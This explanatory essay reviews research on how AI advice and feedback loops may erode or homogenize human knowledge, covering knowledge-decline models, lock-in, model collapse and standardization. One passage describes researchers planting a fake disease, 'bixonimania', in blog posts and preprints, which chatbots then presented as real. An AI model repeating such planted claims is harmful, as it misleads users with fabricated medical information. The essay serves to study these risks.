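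where *k* is how much the community's pooled effort adds and Σ² is how fast old knowledge goes out of date. Suppose, with invented figures, that *X* is 4, Σ² is 0.05 and people's effort adds 1. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, and *X* stays at 4. If AI halves what people add, *X* falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually to 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because worse general knowledge makes effort less worthwhile.

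Whether the fall ever stops depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward drops by 1%. The fall eventually stops if ε is below 4 and continues if it is above 4. When *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², and the effort people make is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With ε at 2, people make half their previous effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With ε at 6, they make only an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling.

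Below that line, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above the line, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Past that threshold, general knowledge shrinks towards zero, however much the community had at the start. The AI advice then becomes worthless too, because in the model, knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge.

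Better advice still improves today's decisions, so people can gain overall while general knowledge declines. Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a certain level, which may be zero, and falls beyond it. Further improvement adds little when advice is already good, and losing more general knowledge does a lot of harm when it is scarce. They consider having a regulator add noise to AI advice, or withhold it until knowledge has recovered. Better ways of pooling what people learn would help at any level of AI accuracy.

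### How much rests on the assumptions

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which total collapse depends. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, makes this one of its five objections, along with the political difficulty of making AI advice deliberately worse. It also stresses that catastrophe is not guaranteed. An elasticity above 4 is high, since it means that a 10% cut in the reward for learning would make people reduce their effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that compulsory training makes effort less elastic in medicine, one of their main examples.

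The model also assumes that people gain nothing by adding to general knowledge. That fits a programmer who fixes a fault and never writes it up, but scientists and teachers earn salaries and reputations for producing and passing on general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and its generations don't overlap. Older people who know a subject could keep teaching it after the young had stopped studying for themselves, which would at least slow the decline.

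The basic version also assumes that AI does not produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI that does, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. They expect this AI to matter most where a computer can check the result, as with formal proofs. They also allow for AI improving the pooling of human knowledge, and their result holds only if pooling improves slowly enough.

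There is some evidence for one link in the argument, that private answers replace public ones. People have posted less on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, since ChatGPT appeared, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* puts the decline at 25%. But a count of posts is not enough to tell whether programmers collectively know less, since some of the missing questions may have been easy ones that the site had already answered.

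A loss of general knowledge would make new claims harder to judge even if AI advice stayed accurate, because someone who has only received advice about individual patients has less to compare those claims with.

### Claims that come back as evidence

Neither model follows a particular false claim. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg followed one about a skin condition it had invented, "bixonimania". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team planted it in two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server. Futurism reports that within weeks Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were discussing it as a real disease. Three researchers in India then cited the fake preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

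The claim therefore went from a publication to chatbots, and separately into a peer-reviewed paper that chatbots could also find. The chatbots probably found the preprints by searching, since a few weeks is a short time to retrain a model. People planted this claim on purpose, but an invented study in a consultancy report could spread the same way.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a loop in which a model searches for documents, finds ones it wrote earlier and bases its next answer on them. The model's answers became less and less varied. Filtering out AI-written documents wouldn't fully solve this, because a person might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about the films it listed in her own words. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar loop, but more slowly and at greater cost.

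Repetition can also strip the qualifications from a claim that was sound to begin with. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems retold news stories to each other 100 times. Places, organizations and central figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifying language disappeared quickly. Telling the last system to write for a human reader raised the average number of surviving details only from 8.7 to 8.8. Few real claims go through 100 retellings, but because hedges were among the first details lost, fewer retellings may be enough to remove them.

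### How a group can become sure of a mistake

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which people learn from an AI system that is learning from them. "Lock-in" is the paper's term for a belief becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives disappear. In the model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own measurements, tells the AI what she believes, and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. She treats this combination as independent evidence even though it includes her own belief, so she counts her own evidence twice.

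Let N be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that people give the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 0.9, the recycled confidence shrinks to 12% of its initial value after 20 trips, and new measurements gradually correct any early error. If the factor is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows almost sevenfold in 20 trips and keeps growing, so new measurements can't correct the error and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

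That threshold is easy to reach because the model assumes the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users' opinions work against lock-in.

The researchers then had 100 copies of a small language model play people who consulted an AI authority about four political and social questions. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But they told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

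Their real-world data are a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users typed, and looked for sudden changes in the trend when OpenAI replaced a model version with a newer one. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three replacements. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

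The researchers call this early-stage evidence. A new version might change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe, for example if it handled political questions differently. The data also can't show that the new versions learned these ideas from users, which the loop requires.

Other models suggest ways to weaken such loops. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that an AI system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't reliably improve what they learn, while systems trained on local or topic-specific data can. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, in which copying others saves effort but spreads until copiers do no better on average than people who learn for themselves, because too many are copying outdated information. Adding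 an AI system to copy from didn't solve this problem, but letting people relearn something for themselves when a copied answer failed did. This solution requires people to notice the failure.

### When models train on their own output

The best-known loop of this kind affects AI systems rather than people. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for what happens when each new model trains on the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first. If 1% of texts hold some view, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a model trained on that sample can't pass the view on. Later, the output narrows to something unlike the original data. In an example that Peterson reproduces, a small ninth-generation model continued a passage about English church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

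Later research has made the outcome look more avoidable. Adding enough human-made data can preserve the original distribution under some conditions, though in one study of image models a small amount of AI-generated data did damage that real data couldn't easily repair. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work suggesting that AI rewrites of real text can make training more efficient, while entirely AI-generated text can make models worse. Developers can choose their training data and have a commercial reason to notice when a model gets worse, but nobody has the same control and incentive when a community's knowledge is narrowing.

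### The case for standardized knowledge

Uniform text may have a benefit that these models leave out. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI reduces variety within each field but argues that it can increase variety overall. Specialists develop vocabularies that outsiders struggle with, so useful ideas stay within their field. If AI puts every field's knowledge into the same plain form, a biologist can pick up an idea from economics and combine it with her own. Research has found that influential papers tend to combine mostly conventional ideas with a few unusual ones, which supports part of this argument.

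This works only if people actively question, adapt and combine what AI gives them, and Ghafouri expects many to defer instead. He models the choice as a comparison of benefits and effort. A person defers when

P(AI) × B − C(AI) > P(own) × B − C(own),

where *P* is the chance of success as she sees it, *B* the benefit and *C* the effort. Suppose success is worth 10, and she gives herself an 80% chance at a cost of 4 and the AI a 70% chance at a cost of 1. Her own work is worth 4 and the AI's 6, so she defers even though she thinks the AI is less likely to be right. Expertise and well-designed institutions would have to change that calculation.

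The readers who gain most from a plain version of another field's work are also the least able to notice what it omits, so they can safely combine ideas from standardized text only if it keeps its qualifications. Unusual ideas also have to survive long enough for someone to find them. AI users in the *Science* study cited somewhat more varied work, which fits Ghafouri's thesis, but nobody has shown that AI-standardized text leads to more or better combinations across fields.

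### What researchers have observed so far

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence from linguistics, psychology and computer science. The most direct evidence is about language. AI-written college essays vary less than human ones and resemble those of wealthier applicants, and writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. Much of the evidence about opinions concerns the models themselves, which tend to reproduce mainstream views and often fail to reflect the range of views within a group, even when told to speak for that group.

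None of this shows that people think more alike. Two people can express opposite views in the same polished style, and a model's narrow range of opinions narrows users' opinions only to the extent that they adopt it. Ghafouri cites an experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later had fewer and more similar ideas when working without it. But that is a short-term effect on generating ideas, and a person can have unoriginal ideas and still judge evidence well.

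Data on research topics cover a longer period. Hao and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that natural scientists who used AI advanced faster in their careers, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and led to less engagement among later studies. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) considers this alongside other findings and calls the evidence on AI and scientific creativity mixed.

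The pattern resembles the models in that each person gains while the group's knowledge narrows. But the study covers several waves of AI tools, including some that analyse data but write no prose, so the cause may differ from the one Peterson describes. For example, machine learning works best with large data sets, which could draw scientists towards topics that already have them. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause. To separate the effect of AI-written text, researchers could compare scientists who use AI only for reading and writing with those who use it only for analysis, and see whether the first group's topics also narrow.
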